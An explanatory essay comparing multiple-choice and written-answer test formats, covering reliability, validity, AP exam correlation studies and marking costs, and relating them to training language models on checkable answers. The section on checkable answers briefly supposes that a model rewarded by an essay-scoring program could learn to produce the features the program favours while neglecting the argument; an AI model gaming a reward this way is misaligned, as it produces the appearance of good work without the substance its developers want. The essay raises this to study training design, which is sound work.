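# Multiple-choice and written-answer tests: what educational testing suggests about training AI on checkable tasks

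## Question formats, and how a test is judged

Educational tests use two broad question formats. A selected-response item, better known as a multiple-choice question, lists several options and the test taker picks one; the wrong options are called distractors. A constructed-response item lists no options, so the test taker must produce the answer, which may be a single word, an essay or a design. The boundary between the two formats is blurry. In *Toward a Framework for Constructed-Response Items*, a study for the American testing organisation ETS, Bennett, Ward and colleagues (1990) arranged question types on a scale from multiple choice to live performance, by how tightly each constrains the response.

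The practical difference is that a machine can mark a multiple-choice answer, and for about a century this has shaped what schools test. AI developers now face a similar choice about what to train on, because one of their main training methods depends on answers that a program can mark.

### How multiple choice spread

Historians disagree about who devised the multiple-choice format. Clarke, Madaus and colleagues (2000), in *Retrospective on educational testing and assessment in the 20th century*, credit Frederick Kelly with devising it in 1914. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of the US Congress, credited Arthur Otis in *Lessons From the Past* (1992). Otis worked on the US Army's intelligence tests in the First World War. Nearly two million recruits took those tests, which made the format familiar, and clerks could mark the sheets by laying a stencil on top. Critics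 complained that multiple choice encouraged memorising and guessing, but by 1930 it was firmly established in American schools.

University admissions followed. The College Board, which had examined applicants by essay since 1901, gave the new, mostly multiple-choice SAT to about 8,000 candidates in 1926. It had abandoned its essay exams by the late 1940s, partly because studies found that the SAT predicted college performance just as well.

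Machines then replaced the clerks. IBM launched its 805 Test Scoring Machine in 1937, according to the education-technology blog Hack Education (2015); it sensed pencil marks electrically, and the Iowa professor E. F. Lindquist later designed a system that read them optically. Clarke and colleagues write that the high-speed scanner of 1955 let a state test every pupil for two or three dollars each and have the results within a month. The number of states with a mandatory assessment programme rose from one in 1960 to 35 by 1985.

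### One piece of knowledge, asked four ways

To make a fair comparison of which of three brands of paper towel soaks up the most water, a pupil has to treat all three the same way.

A multiple-choice item might describe four plans for the experiment and ask which one is fair. The pupil has to recognise the sound plan, and the marker only compares a letter with a key. A short-answer question might ask for two things to keep the same. The pupil has to think of them unprompted, and the marker needs a list of acceptable answers and some judgement about unusual answers, such as whether "how wet it gets" counts as the amount of water.

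For an essay, the teacher could describe a classmate's botched experiment and ask what went wrong and how to do it better. The pupil has to find the fault, put an argument in order and write it clearly. The marker works from a rubric, a set of guidelines for awarding points. Livingston (2009), in *Constructed-Response Test Questions*, distinguishes analytic scoring, where the marker gives points for listed features, from holistic scoring, where the marker compares the answer with samples and gives one overall grade. Markers agree with each other more often under analytic scoring, but it suits only questions where the important features can be listed in advance and judged one at a time, and most of what makes writing good can't be judged that way.

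For the practical task, the teacher gives the pupil three towels and some water. The pupil has to measure, cope with drips and notice when a trial has gone wrong, while someone who knows what to look for watches. Educators usually use the term "performance assessment" for extended tasks like the essay and the experiment, but usage varies. Livingston reserves it for tasks that can't be done with pencil and paper, while OTA also applied it to short answers.

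The towel experiment comes from a real project that OTA describes in a later chapter of the same 1992 study. Researchers gave fifth and sixth graders three hands-on science tasks, including the towels, and then built cheaper substitutes for them. Trained judges could score the experiments consistently, and the children's scores were only moderately related to their scores on a conventional multiple-choice science test. The notebooks that children kept during the experiments could acceptably replace direct observation, but a computer simulation could not, and neither could written questions about the same procedures, whether short-answer or multiple-choice. These findings were preliminary. A child who did well on one experiment often did badly on another, so part of the mismatch between the experiments and their substitutes may be noise in the experiments themselves.

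### Guessing, eliminating and working backwards

A list of options gives the test taker information. On a test of 40 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing and guesses blindly will get 10 right on average. Someone who knows 20 answers and guesses the rest will average 25. If that person can rule out two wrong options on every remaining question, the average rises to 30. Ruling out wrong options takes some knowledge, so the extra marks aren't pure luck, but the same person might have scored 20 on a short-answer test.

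Options also let people solve a problem by working backwards from the answers. One SAT mathematics question says that 70 theatre tickets cost $50 altogether, at $1 for an adult and 50 cents for a child, and asks how many were children's tickets. A test taker can reason that 70 adult tickets would have cost $70 and that each child's ticket takes 50 cents off, so the $20 difference means 40 children's tickets. With options on the page, they can skip this reasoning and try each number until one fits. If 40 children's tickets cost $20 and 30 adult tickets cost $30, the total is $50, as required.

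For *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve … SAT-Mathematics Items*, Katz, Friedman and colleagues (1996) asked 55 high-school students to think aloud while solving ten SAT mathematics problems with options and ten matching ones without. The students averaged 7.6 right with options and 7.0 without. Nearly all of the gap came from students who did the problems without options first, and the researchers suspect that the others had learned something useful from the multiple-choice half. On the problems where format made a large difference, the wrong answer a student first reached was often not among the options, so the student knew it was wrong. The researchers were surprised that students also estimated answers and checked them against the problem when they had no options. They concluded that the two formats measure about the same thing for questions of this sort. However, the sample was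 small, and every question had a single numerical answer, so one would expect the formats to differ least here.

One way to counter guessing is to make the distractors more tempting, but Livingston objects that a nearly correct option can lure away people who would have given the right answer unprompted. Adding distractors has caused related problems in AI testing. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a revision of a well-known multiple-choice benchmark for language models, in which a model had written extra distractors. The revision lowered the models' accuracy, but it also introduced implausible distractors and questions with more than one correct answer.

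Language models can also do better than chance on some questions when they see only the options. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a list containing Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. Or it might work out that the missing question was probably about recycling, which takes much of the knowledge the question was meant to test. Balepur and colleagues count only the shortcut as a flaw.

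### Construct, reliability and validity

A test's construct is the ability or knowledge it is meant to measure, such as the ability to plan a fair experiment.

Reliability is about consistency. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, defines it as the extent to which scores agree across different occasions, different editions of a test, or different people marking the same answers. Imagine a pupil who could sit fresh versions of one test hundreds of times without learning or tiring. The scores would scatter around an average, which specialists call the true score, and the standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error of measurement. The usual reliability coefficient compares this error with the spread of scores in the whole group:

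reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 10, and so a variance of 100. If the standard error is 3 points, error accounts for 9 of that 100 and reliability is 0.91. If the standard error is 6 points, error accounts for 36 and reliability is 0.64. Suppose also that two pupils have true scores of 72 and 68. If the errors follow a bell curve, the weaker pupil will outscore the stronger one about one time in six on the more reliable test, and about one time in three on the less reliable one.

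Adding questions makes a test more reliable because chance errors partly cancel. Doubling the number of similar questions doubles the differences between pupils' true totals, which multiplies their variance by four, while the variance of the errors only doubles. A test with a reliability of 0.64 then reaches 256 ÷ (256 + 72), or 0.78. Reaching 0.91 would take nearly six times as many questions as the original test. This gives multiple choice an advantage, since a pupil can answer dozens of such questions in the time it takes to write one essay. However, a single coefficient may account for disagreement between markers but not for the luck of which essay topic came up. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026), a chapter in the field's current handbook, therefore treats the coefficient as only one of many measures of consistency.

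A test can produce consistent scores that are wrong. If the answer key contains a mistake, pupils who know the right answer lose the same point every time. Validity is the separate question of what the scores mean. In *Validity* (2014), a chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, three American professional associations define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. They consider it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without qualification. For instance, evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in suitable courses doesn't show that it evaluates their teachers fairly.

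The associations describe two ways a test can mismeasure its construct. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test measures too little. For example, a multiple-choice item on the paper towels leaves out the work of coming up with a plan. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where scores depend on something extraneous. In the essay on the botched experiment, a pupil who understands the fault perfectly may lose marks for clumsy prose. Switching from one format to the other can fix one of these problems and introduce the other.

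### Three questions about a substitute

A proposal to replace written answers with multiple choice raises at least three questions, and evidence on one does little to answer the others.

Two formats have construct equivalence if, apart from measurement error, they put people who haven't trained specially for either in the same order. In *A Comparison of Open-Ended and Multiple-Choice Question Formats for the Quantitative Section*, Bridgeman (1993) studied an American graduate admissions test. Candidates answered mathematics questions without options by filling in numbers on a grid. Results on individual questions differed between the two formats, but total scores had very similar correlations with other test scores and university grades, and the effect of format did not differ significantly by sex or ethnic group. By contrast, Livingston cites studies in which, when women and men did equally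 well on multiple choice, women typically did better on the constructed-response questions. Both results can be right, because Bridgeman's candidates supplied numbers, while the studies Livingston cites include one of a history examination.

Cost is easier to measure. OTA reports an estimate, from a review of several ETS programmes, that testing with a single essay of 20 to 40 minutes cost three to five times as much as testing with 150 to 200 machine-scored questions. Another estimate was that marking a writing test cost five to ten times as much as marking a multiple-choice one. Supporters of performance assessment replied that teachers learn from marking together, so part of the cost is for training. OTA thought there was too little data to judge.

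A format's effects are hardest to determine once learners and teachers know the format and have something to gain from it. Most of the evidence that the formats agree comes from testing one group of people once, and Livingston uses an analogy to explain why that isn't enough. Among schoolchildren, height and strength go together, so a ranking by height would be a fair guide to who is strong. But three months of physical training would make the children stronger without making them any taller, so measuring their height would show no progress. Pupils who learn to write better arguments may likewise show little gain on multiple-choice tests.

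Teachers whose schools are judged on multiple-choice results have a strong incentive to spend lessons on what those questions cover. Scores may then rise more than the ability they are meant to measure, which researchers call score inflation. Some have proposed judging a test partly by whether it leads people to teach and learn the right things, a property known as systemic validity.

### Checkable answers in AI training

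Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains AI language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem, usually several times. The program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running tests on the model's code, then assigns a reward, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This process repeats many times during training, so the checking has to be fast, cheap and accurate. Many problems in mathematics and programming can be checked this way.

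Essays and advice can't be checked against a stored answer. When someone asks whether to leave their job, two good replies may differ in what they stress and even in what they recommend, and the result may not be known for years. Some programs do grade prose. ETS's e-rater agrees with human markers about as closely as they agree with one another, but Livingston explains that it predicts their grade from linguistic features of the essay, without understanding it. A model rewarded by such a program could learn to produce those features while neglecting the argument.

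One way around the problem is a converted proxy task, in which a developer turns an open-ended task into a question with a checkable answer. For example, the developer could remove a paragraph from a good essay and ask the model which of four paragraphs belongs in the gap. The program then only has to compare letters. The developer hopes that a model that gets better at choosing paragraphs will also get better at writing them.

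Educators have long had a similar hope for pupils, but it is unclear how far their experience applies to AI. Much of the evidence on test formats concerns how tests rank people who learned their subject in the ordinary way, through lessons, homework and conversation. In RLVR the score is used to change the model, so evidence about teaching and studying for a test is probably a closer comparison, though still a loose one. A language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of prose by this stage, so practice at choosing answers might draw out an ability to write that it already has, which one could not expect of a pupil who has never written an essay.

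## Advanced Placement computer science: do the two formats measure the same thing?

American high-school students can take college-level courses through the College Board's Advanced Placement (AP) programme. Each course ends in an exam graded from 1 to 5, and many universities give credit for a 3 or better. Most of these exams have a multiple-choice section and a written section, so thousands of students answer both kinds of question about the same course in a single sitting. That makes AP results convenient for checking whether the two formats measure the same thing (construct equivalence).

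In the 1980s, the written section of the Advanced Placement computer science exam asked students to write programs in Pascal, while a multiple-choice question might ask what a given line of code does. One might expect these to be separate skills, just as some people read a foreign language well but can hardly speak it. Bennett, Rock and Wang (1991) tested this expectation against students' exam scores in *Equivalence of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*.

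### One ability or two

Bennett and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved ability that would explain why people who do well on one question tend to do well on another. Researchers decide in advance which factor affects answers to which questions, and a computer then estimates the link strengths that best reproduce the correlations in the data. Bennett's team started with a model of two factors, one for each format, and compared it with a model in which a single factor affected answers to all the questions.

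The two models predict different correlations between multiple-choice and written scores. Suppose each multiple-choice score correlates at 0.8 with the ability behind it, and each written score at 0.7. Under either model, two multiple-choice scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two written scores at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If the same ability lies behind both formats, a multiple-choice score and a written score should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If the formats draw on two abilities that correlate at 0.8, that figure drops to 0.45. A second ability would therefore show up as lower correlations between formats than the correlations within each format predict.

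Bennett and colleagues split the students at random into two halves, analyzed each separately, and preferred the one-factor model both times. Their earlier report for ETS, *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items* (1990), describes it as the model that fitted best, while the 1991 article calls it the most parsimonious fit. The later wording is more exact. A one-factor model is a two-factor model with the correlation between the factors fixed at 1, so the two-factor model always fits the data at least as closely. Researchers choose the simpler model when the second factor improves the fit too little to matter. Repeating the analysis on a second half guards against a chance result from the sampling of students, but both halves answered the same questions, so the result could still reflect peculiarities of that one exam.

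Bennett and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. One is that the questions in both formats require some of the same mental processes. Students must follow code step by step both to work out what it does and to check whether a program they are writing works. The other is that a one-year course gives students little opportunity to develop the two skills separately. If the first explanation is right, scores on the two formats should also agree among professional programmers, but if the second is right, the agreement may hold only for beginners who have had much the same lessons.

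One question from the 1988 exam fits the first explanation well. It asked about the Pascal statement "b := (b = false)", where b is a variable that can be either true or false. The part in brackets checks whether b is false, and the statement stores the answer in b, so true becomes false and false becomes true. Someone who skims the line may think it sets b to false. Most multiple-choice questions on the exam had few significant correlations with the rest of it, which is unsurprising for single questions. In *The Mystery of "b := (b = false)"*, Reges identified five that correlated with many other parts, and this one stood out. Reges suggests that these questions may test general programming aptitude. If so, a question that takes seconds to mark can draw on much the same ability as writing a program, though five questions are limited evidence.

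Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) found slightly less agreement between the two formats than Bennett and colleagues had. In *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?*, they analysed the AP exams in computer science and chemistry and concluded that the written sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. However, students' written answers agreed with one another more than that shared proficiency could explain, by a small but statistically significant amount. This extra agreement might reflect a real skill in producing answers, or something less interesting, such as how well a student copes with long questions under time pressure. Factor analysis can't identify the cause.

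### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

A simpler approach is to correlate students' totals on the two sections, but chance errors lower the correlation. Even if both sections measured exactly the same ability, lucky guesses and harsh markers would keep students' scores from correlating perfectly. Psychologists have long corrected for this using each section's reliability.

The correction follows from the definition of reliability. Treat each observed score as a true score plus a chance error, and assume that errors on one section are unrelated to errors on the other and to anyone's true score. The errors then contribute nothing to the covariance of the two sections, which is the extent to which their scores rise and fall together. But the errors do widen the spread of scores on each section, and an ordinary correlation divides by those spreads:

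r = covariance ÷ (SD₁ × SD₂)

Here SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the observed scores. Since reliability is the true scores' share of the observed variance, reliabilities of r₁ and r₂ mean that the true scores have standard deviations of √r₁ × SD₁ and √r₂ × SD₂. Putting these in place of the observed spreads gives the correlation between true scores:

corrected correlation = covariance ÷ (√r₁ × SD₁ × √r₂ × SD₂) = r ÷ √(r₁ × r₂)

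In *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items*, Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer (1993) report the necessary figures for several AP exams as medians for 1982 to 1986.

| AP exam | Correlation between sections | Reliability of multiple choice | Reliability of written section | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
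| Computer science | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| European history | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.78 |

For computer science, the raw correlation between the two sections is 0.80. Dividing it by √(0.88 × 0.79), or 0.834, to correct for the sections' imperfect reliability gives 0.96, which agrees with the factor analyses. In European history the raw correlation is only 0.50, but much of the shortfall comes from the written section's very low reliability, and the corrected correlation is 0.78.

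That still leaves a real difference between the two formats on the history exam. If testing were thorough enough to remove chance errors, and the abilities measured by the two formats both followed a bell curve, two history students picked at random would rank in opposite orders on the two formats more than one time in five. In computer science, this would happen about one time in eleven.

The corrected figures are uncertain because all three inputs are estimates. The chemistry figure, for example, is slightly above 1 before rounding, which is impossible for a true correlation. The correction is especially sensitive to a low reliability estimate. If the reliability of the written history section were 0.60, the corrected correlation would fall from 0.78 to 0.68. The correction also assumes that errors on the two sections are unrelated, which is doubtful because a student who slept badly may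 do worse on both. Shared errors like this make the sections agree for reasons unrelated to ability, so the corrected correlation comes out too high.

### How multiple choice can predict an essay better than another essay does

Suppose the history students sat a second written section, with new topics but otherwise interchangeable with the first. Both would measure the same ability, so their true scores would correlate perfectly, and solving the formula for the observed correlation gives √(0.46 × 0.46), or 0.46. Multiple-choice scores correlate at 0.50 with the written section. The multiple-choice section would therefore predict students' marks on the second written section slightly better than the first written section would, even though it measures a partly different ability.

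Multiple choice predicts better here because its scores are much less noisy. In general, it predicts scores on a new written section better than an old written section does whenever the corrected correlation between the two formats exceeds √(r₂ ÷ r₁), where r₁ is the reliability of the multiple-choice section and r₂ is the reliability of the written section. In European history, the threshold is about 0.71 and the corrected correlation is 0.78. The threshold falls as essay marks get noisier.

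Multiple choice loses its advantage in predicting written work when more essays are used. The average of two written sections would correlate at 0.54 with a third. If a study finds that multiple choice predicted later written work better than earlier written work did, part of the reason may be that the earlier work included too few essays. Adding essays would take more testing time and cost more to mark.

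### Other subjects

AP exams put different questions in each section, so a gap between sections could come from the content rather than the format. Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, avoided this problem by testing the same content in different formats. They prepared two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two of verbal comprehension questions, each in three versions. One version had no options, one was ordinary multiple choice, and one used the Coombs format, in which test takers cross out every option they believe is wrong. They gave all twelve tests to 199 eighth-graders.

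In mathematics, Traub and Fisher couldn't reject the hypothesis that the three versions measured the same thing. In verbal comprehension, the version without options differed from both multiple-choice versions. They had also tested pupils' memory, willingness to take risks and ability to follow directions, which might explain why some children do better in one format. But these traits didn't correlate as expected with the minor factors in the data, and only one of those factors even weakly resembled an effect of format. With 199 pupils, the study could easily have missed small differences in mathematics. The verbal difference is harder to dismiss, but the study can't explain it.

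The two formats can agree on verbal questions as well as numerical ones. Ward (1981), in *A Comparison of Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Forms of Verbal Aptitude Tests*, tested three kinds of verbal question in ordinary multiple choice and in three formats where people had to produce the answers. For sentence completion and antonyms, the format made no difference to how the tests correlated with one another. Both tasks require only a word or two, so what someone has to produce may matter more than whether the subject is verbal.

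Rodriguez (2003) reached a related conclusion in *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items*, a meta-analysis of this literature. Rodriguez identified 67 studies, of which 29 reported a total of 56 correlations between the formats, and corrected these for unreliability. The correlations varied widely, but averaged about 0.95 when both versions of a question used the same stem (the part that poses the problem). The average was lower when the stems differed, and lowest for essay questions, at around 0.8.

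The figure for matched stems best isolates the effect of the answer options, but it probably isn't the right one for deciding whether to drop an essay. Examiners usually set essays because they want students to do something that doesn't fit into a multiple-choice question, so the essay has no matching item to replace it. A history teacher can remove the options from a question about who won an election and get much the same information, but a question about why the losing party collapsed has no such multiple-choice equivalent.

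More recent AP data are similar. Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016), in *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, studied ten sets of results from six AP exams given between 2008 and 2010. The corrected correlations between the two formats were 0.77 and 0.78 for English literature, about 0.81 for English language, between 0.89 and 0.92 for the three history exams, and 0.96 for physics. In history, students who did well on one kind of question mostly did well on the other, even though the questions can look very different. Wang and colleagues cite a multiple-choice question about what a particular Supreme Court ruling upheld, which seems to need only one remembered fact. In a written question they cite, students were given letters, essays and a table of occupations and asked how ideals of American womanhood changed between the Revolution and the Civil War, which seems to need a good deal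 of historical reasoning.

For European history, the correlation is also well above the 0.78 from the 1980s. Better marking would raise the raw correlation but should leave the corrected one roughly unchanged. Either the exam changed or at least one of the estimates is inaccurate, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on any single corrected figure.

Wang and colleagues then examined how often ignoring the differences between formats would affect a student's grade. They fitted a bi-factor model, which assumes one general ability behind all the questions plus a skill specific to each format. They used it to simulate 10,000 students at a time, so that they knew each student's true grade, and then scored the simulated answers with both a single-ability model and the bi-factor model. For the 2010 English literature exam, the single-ability model gave 60.9% of students the right grade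 and the bi-factor model 65.6%. For physics, the figures were 76.7% and 77.1%.

The difference never reached five percentage points. Wang and colleagues found this surprisingly small, though they calculate that it would mean nearly 14,000 more correct grades among 300,000 English literature candidates. Both methods scored the written answers as well as the multiple-choice ones and differed only in how they combined them, so the result doesn't show that the College Board could drop the essays and misgrade fewer than 5% of students. The simulated exams had just three written questions each, and the researchers expect format-specific skills to matter more when there are more written questions.

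### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation depends on how people stand relative to one another, so it is unaffected by anything that shifts everyone's score by the same amount. If every student loses ten marks when the options are removed, the correlation between the formats can still be perfect. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment with matched mathematics questions in which the versions without options were harder but separated strong from weak pupils about equally well. A uniform shift doesn't matter to a university that wants to admit the best hundred applicants, but it does when an exam board has set a pass mark of 60, or when someone wants to know what a student or a language model can do without being shown the answer.

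Differences between groups, such as the one Livingston noted between women and men, can go unnoticed in the same way, because they hardly lower the correlation between the formats. Bennett, who led the computer science study, has also written that constructed-response questions sometimes reduce the disadvantage of particular groups, especially women.

Suppose men and women are equally good at a subject and there are equal numbers of each. A written test measures everyone perfectly. A multiple-choice test does too, except that it places women a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men of the same ability. The correlation between the two tests would still be 0.995. On one AP exam, roughly 11% of students get the highest grade. If the same share got the highest grade on this multiple-choice test, it would go to about 13% of men and only 9% of women. Examiners would notice the gap only if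 they compared the groups directly. They would then have to decide which test was at fault since, for all they knew, the written test might be rewarding neat prose.

A test's precision can also vary with pupils' ability, and a single reliability coefficient averages over that variation. Schult and Sparfeldt (2016) compared the formats in two large international surveys of fourth-graders, one in reading and one in mathematics. Multiple-choice questions were more precise for pupils near the average, while constructed-response questions were more precise for very weak and very strong pupils.

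A high correlation between two formats is therefore only part of the case for treating them as equivalent. Messick (1991), in *Trait Equivalence as Construct Validity of Score Interpretation Across Multiple Methods*, also asks whether the two sets of scores relate similarly to other things, and whether both stay distinct from measures of other abilities. Bridgeman's study of the graduate admissions test did part of this by comparing correlations with university grades. The evidence for equivalence is weaker for language skills. *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Ability* reports that a substantial part of the variation in scores on particular skills came from the format or was unique to a single measure, especially for constructed response. Two tests named for the same skill may therefore measure rather different things, although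 the unique part of the variation includes chance error, so not all of it counts against equivalence.

### The argument for dropping essays in medicine

The physician Richard Hift defended multiple choice more boldly in a 2014 review, *Should essays and other "open-ended"-type questions retain a place in written summative assessment in clinical medicine?* He found no good evidence that only open-ended questions test higher-order thinking when both kinds of question are well made, though many medical teachers believe this. He also argued that multiple-choice results may correlate better than open-ended results with graduates' competence in practice.

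Hift's explanation is that students do the reasoning before they look at the options. A good medical question describes a patient's symptoms, history and test results in detail, then asks for a diagnosis or the next step. To answer it, a student has to work out what is wrong, as a doctor does. Since multiple choice is also cheaper and more reliable, Hift suggests that medical schools consider phasing out open-ended questions in final written exams.

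I would not put much weight on the stronger correlation with later competence, because a more reliable test has an advantage in predicting almost anything, as the history essays illustrate.

 

The options may also help students more than Hift allows. Sam and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, gave about 1,400 final-year students at 20 British medical schools the same 50 clinical questions twice, first without options and then with them. The students scored considerably higher with options. Some of them had evidently recognised a diagnosis they couldn't produce unprompted, as doctors have to do with patients. Hift may still be right about ranking, since the same students may come top either way, but a final exam in medicine also has to certify that each graduate knows enough. The study doesn't make a case for essays, because the questions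 without options needed only a few words in reply, which a computer can largely mark.

Hift limits the proposal to exams at the end of training and leaves open whether it would suit earlier tests, because the format of a test may change how students learn. The AP results can't show whether it does, because students knew they would face both sections, and they and their teachers had reason to prepare for both. The corrected correlation of 0.96 in computer science comes from students who had spent a year writing programs as well as answering questions about them.

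If the College Board had dropped the written section, some teachers might have replaced programming practice with multiple-choice drills. If the drills had raised every student's multiple-choice score by ten marks without teaching any programming, the correlation between the formats would have stayed the same. The correlation would have fallen if only some classes had drilled, but only someone who still gave the written test could have noticed. Bennett and colleagues suspected that one year of shared lessons had given the two skills little chance to diverge. A year of drilling in one format would give them that chance, and correlations from students who weren't drilled this way can't predict how far the skills would diverge.

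## Advanced Placement chemistry and history: what each format costs for a given reliability

When two formats measure much the same ability, an exam board can choose between them by comparing the time students spend answering and the money it spends on marking. A fair comparison has to hold reliability fixed, because saving time or money is of little use if the scores are noisy. Lukhele and colleagues made this comparison for two AP exams, using the answers of 18,462 students who took chemistry in 1989 and 82,842 who took US history in 1988.

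### Information per minute

They measured precision with a quantity called test information. A question gives a lot of information about students at some level of ability if a small difference in ability there makes a large difference to their chance of getting it right. A question that nearly all of them get right does little to separate the stronger from the weaker, while one that about half get right separates them best. Information from separate questions adds up, and it converts directly into a margin of error:

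standard error = 1 ÷ √information

A test with an information of 4 has a standard error of 0.5 standard deviations of ability in the group. Halving that error takes an information of 16, or four times as many questions of the same quality. Because information adds up across questions, researchers can compare the formats by dividing each one's information by the minutes its questions take.

In chemistry, 75 minutes of multiple choice was as reliable as about 185 minutes of written problems. The 185-minute figure is an extrapolation, since no AP written section is that long. The gap was much wider in history, where essays gave 5 to 11% as much information per minute as multiple choice.

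In *Improving the Information Value of Performance Items in Large Scale Assessments*, Pearson and Garavaglia (1997) report that one written chemistry problem took as long as 16 multiple-choice questions, which together gave twice as much information. A long problem covers only a small part of the course, so a student who happened to revise that part has an advantage. Sixteen short questions cover more of the course, which makes the score depend less on luck.

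The exams also let students choose some of their written questions. Lukhele and colleagues found that knowing which questions a student had chosen was almost as informative as the marks for the answers, presumably because strong and weak students tend to pick different ones. Recording a choice costs nothing, but no exam board could award credit for it for long, because weak students would make the same choices once they heard which ones earned credit.

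### How much longer a written test has to be

The reasoning that showed why doubling a test makes it more reliable works for any length. With k times as many similar questions, the variance of true scores grows by k² and the variance of errors only by k. In a section with reliability r, true scores make up a share r of the variance and errors the remaining 1 − r, so the longer section has

new reliability = k²r ÷ (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

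This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Solving it for k gives the lengthening needed to reach a target reliability R:

k = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R))

The written section of AP chemistry had a reliability of 0.77 in the 1980s, against 0.91 for multiple choice. To match that, the written section would need to be (0.91 × 0.23) ÷ (0.77 × 0.09), or about three times as long. In European history, raising the written section's reliability from 0.46 to 0.90 would require (0.90 × 0.54) ÷ (0.46 × 0.10), or nearly eleven times the length. These calculations assume that the extra questions are as good as the old ones and that students don't tire, which is unlikely in an exam eleven times as long.

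The cost of marking grows in the same proportion. If marking one student's history essays cost $5, marking enough essays to match the reliability of the multiple-choice section would cost about $53. Wainer and Thissen (1993), in *Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores*, therefore proposed comparing formats by both reliability per minute and reliability per dollar. In chemistry, most of the case against written problems was the cost of marking them. They were about 40% as efficient as multiple choice per minute of students' time, but Wainer and Thissen estimated that a written test as reliable as the multiple-choice one would cost about $30 to score, compared with about one cent. That made written problems about one three-thousandth as efficient per dollar of marking.

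### Why adding a section can make an exam less reliable

Adding the written section lowered the reliability of the total score in five of the seven AP exams for which Lukhele and colleagues give figures, even though one might expect a longer exam to be more reliable.

In European history, adding the essays lowers the reliability of the total score. If both sections are scaled so that their scores have a variance of 1, errors account for 0.10 of the variance in multiple choice and 0.54 in the essays. The sections correlate at 0.50, so the variance of their sum is 1 + 1 + (2 × 0.50), or 3, and the error variance is 0.64. The reliability of the total is 1 − (0.64 ÷ 3), or 0.79, compared with 0.90 for multiple choice alone. The essays add a lot of error and don't agree with multiple choice closely enough to make up for it. In chemistry, where the written section had less error and agreed better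 with multiple choice, the same calculation gives 0.91, so the written section makes almost no difference.

Much of the loss of reliability in the history exam comes from weighting the two sections equally. If the essays made up a tenth of the total score, its reliability would be about 0.905, very slightly higher than that of multiple choice alone. Adding a less reliable section can still improve the total's reliability if its weight is small enough.

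*Multivariate Generalizability Analyses of Mixed-Format Advanced Placement Exams* (Powers and Brennan, 2009) studied how this weighting affects reliability, using 20,000 students from each of two exams, AP biology and AP world history. In world history, the 70 multiple-choice questions had a reliability of 0.89 and the three written questions 0.69. Each section carried half the points, and the total score had a reliability of 0.88. Raising the multiple-choice share to 60% would have raised that to 0.90. For both exams, reliability peaked when multiple choice carried between 80 and 90% of the points. The actual share in biology was 60%, and Powers and Brennan doubted that test developers would ever let the written share fall below 40%.

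They also tried replacing one of the three world history questions with 50 more multiple-choice questions, which take about the same time. The reliability of the total dropped to 0.85, even though multiple choice yields a lot of information per minute, because the written section still carried half the points and now rested on two answers. A similar exchange made the biology exam a little less reliable. An exam board that adds multiple-choice questions for their efficiency also has to change how the sections are weighted.

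### Hands-on tasks

Experiments cost even more, because someone has to buy, pack and replace the equipment. Stecher and Klein (1997), in *The Cost of Science Performance Assessments in Large-Scale Testing Programs*, used a field trial with more than 2,000 fifth- and sixth-graders to estimate the cost of developing, running and marking hands-on science tasks. The tasks cost about three times as much as written assessments with open-ended questions. Using cheaper equipment, and classroom teachers instead of trained administrators, could cut the cost by up to half, though the data might be worse.

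*Costs, Values and Uses of Performance Assessment*, a research summary by FairTest, an advocacy group that favours performance tasks, puts their cost at about 20 times that of multiple choice for individual scores with a reliability of at least 0.80. But it reports that for class or school averages, the two formats are almost equally reliable for the same testing time.

Averaging over pupils cancels much of the luck in any one child's result. A state can also give different tasks to different children, which is called matrix sampling, so that a school's average covers many tasks though each child does only one or two. CRESST (1993), an American research centre on testing, described a study of performance assessments in which most of the measurement error came from children doing well on one task and badly on another. The researchers concluded that even a score for a whole school needs a large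 number of tasks. Matrix sampling can supply them without making each child do them all, but it can't produce a fair grade for each child.

### Does any measurement reason for written questions remain?

Lukhele and colleagues concluded that there was no good measurement reason to include written questions. For the chemistry exam, this is hard to fault if the goal is to rank the students who took it. The corrected correlation between the multiple-choice and written sections was about 1, so the written problems seem to have measured the same thing more slowly and at much greater expense.

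The argument is weaker for history, where the corrected correlation was 0.78 in the 1980s. When two sections measure partly different abilities, maximising reliability is a poor guide because it gives more weight to whichever ability is easier to measure. If a board cares equally about the two abilities behind the European history sections, multiple-choice scores alone would correlate at 0.89 with the average of the two true abilities, and so would a total that weighted both sections equally. A total with three parts multiple choice to one part essay would correlate at 0.92. On these figures, essays should get about a quarter of the marks on measurement grounds alone, even though their scores are less reliable. The improvement is small, and a board might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the cost of marking.

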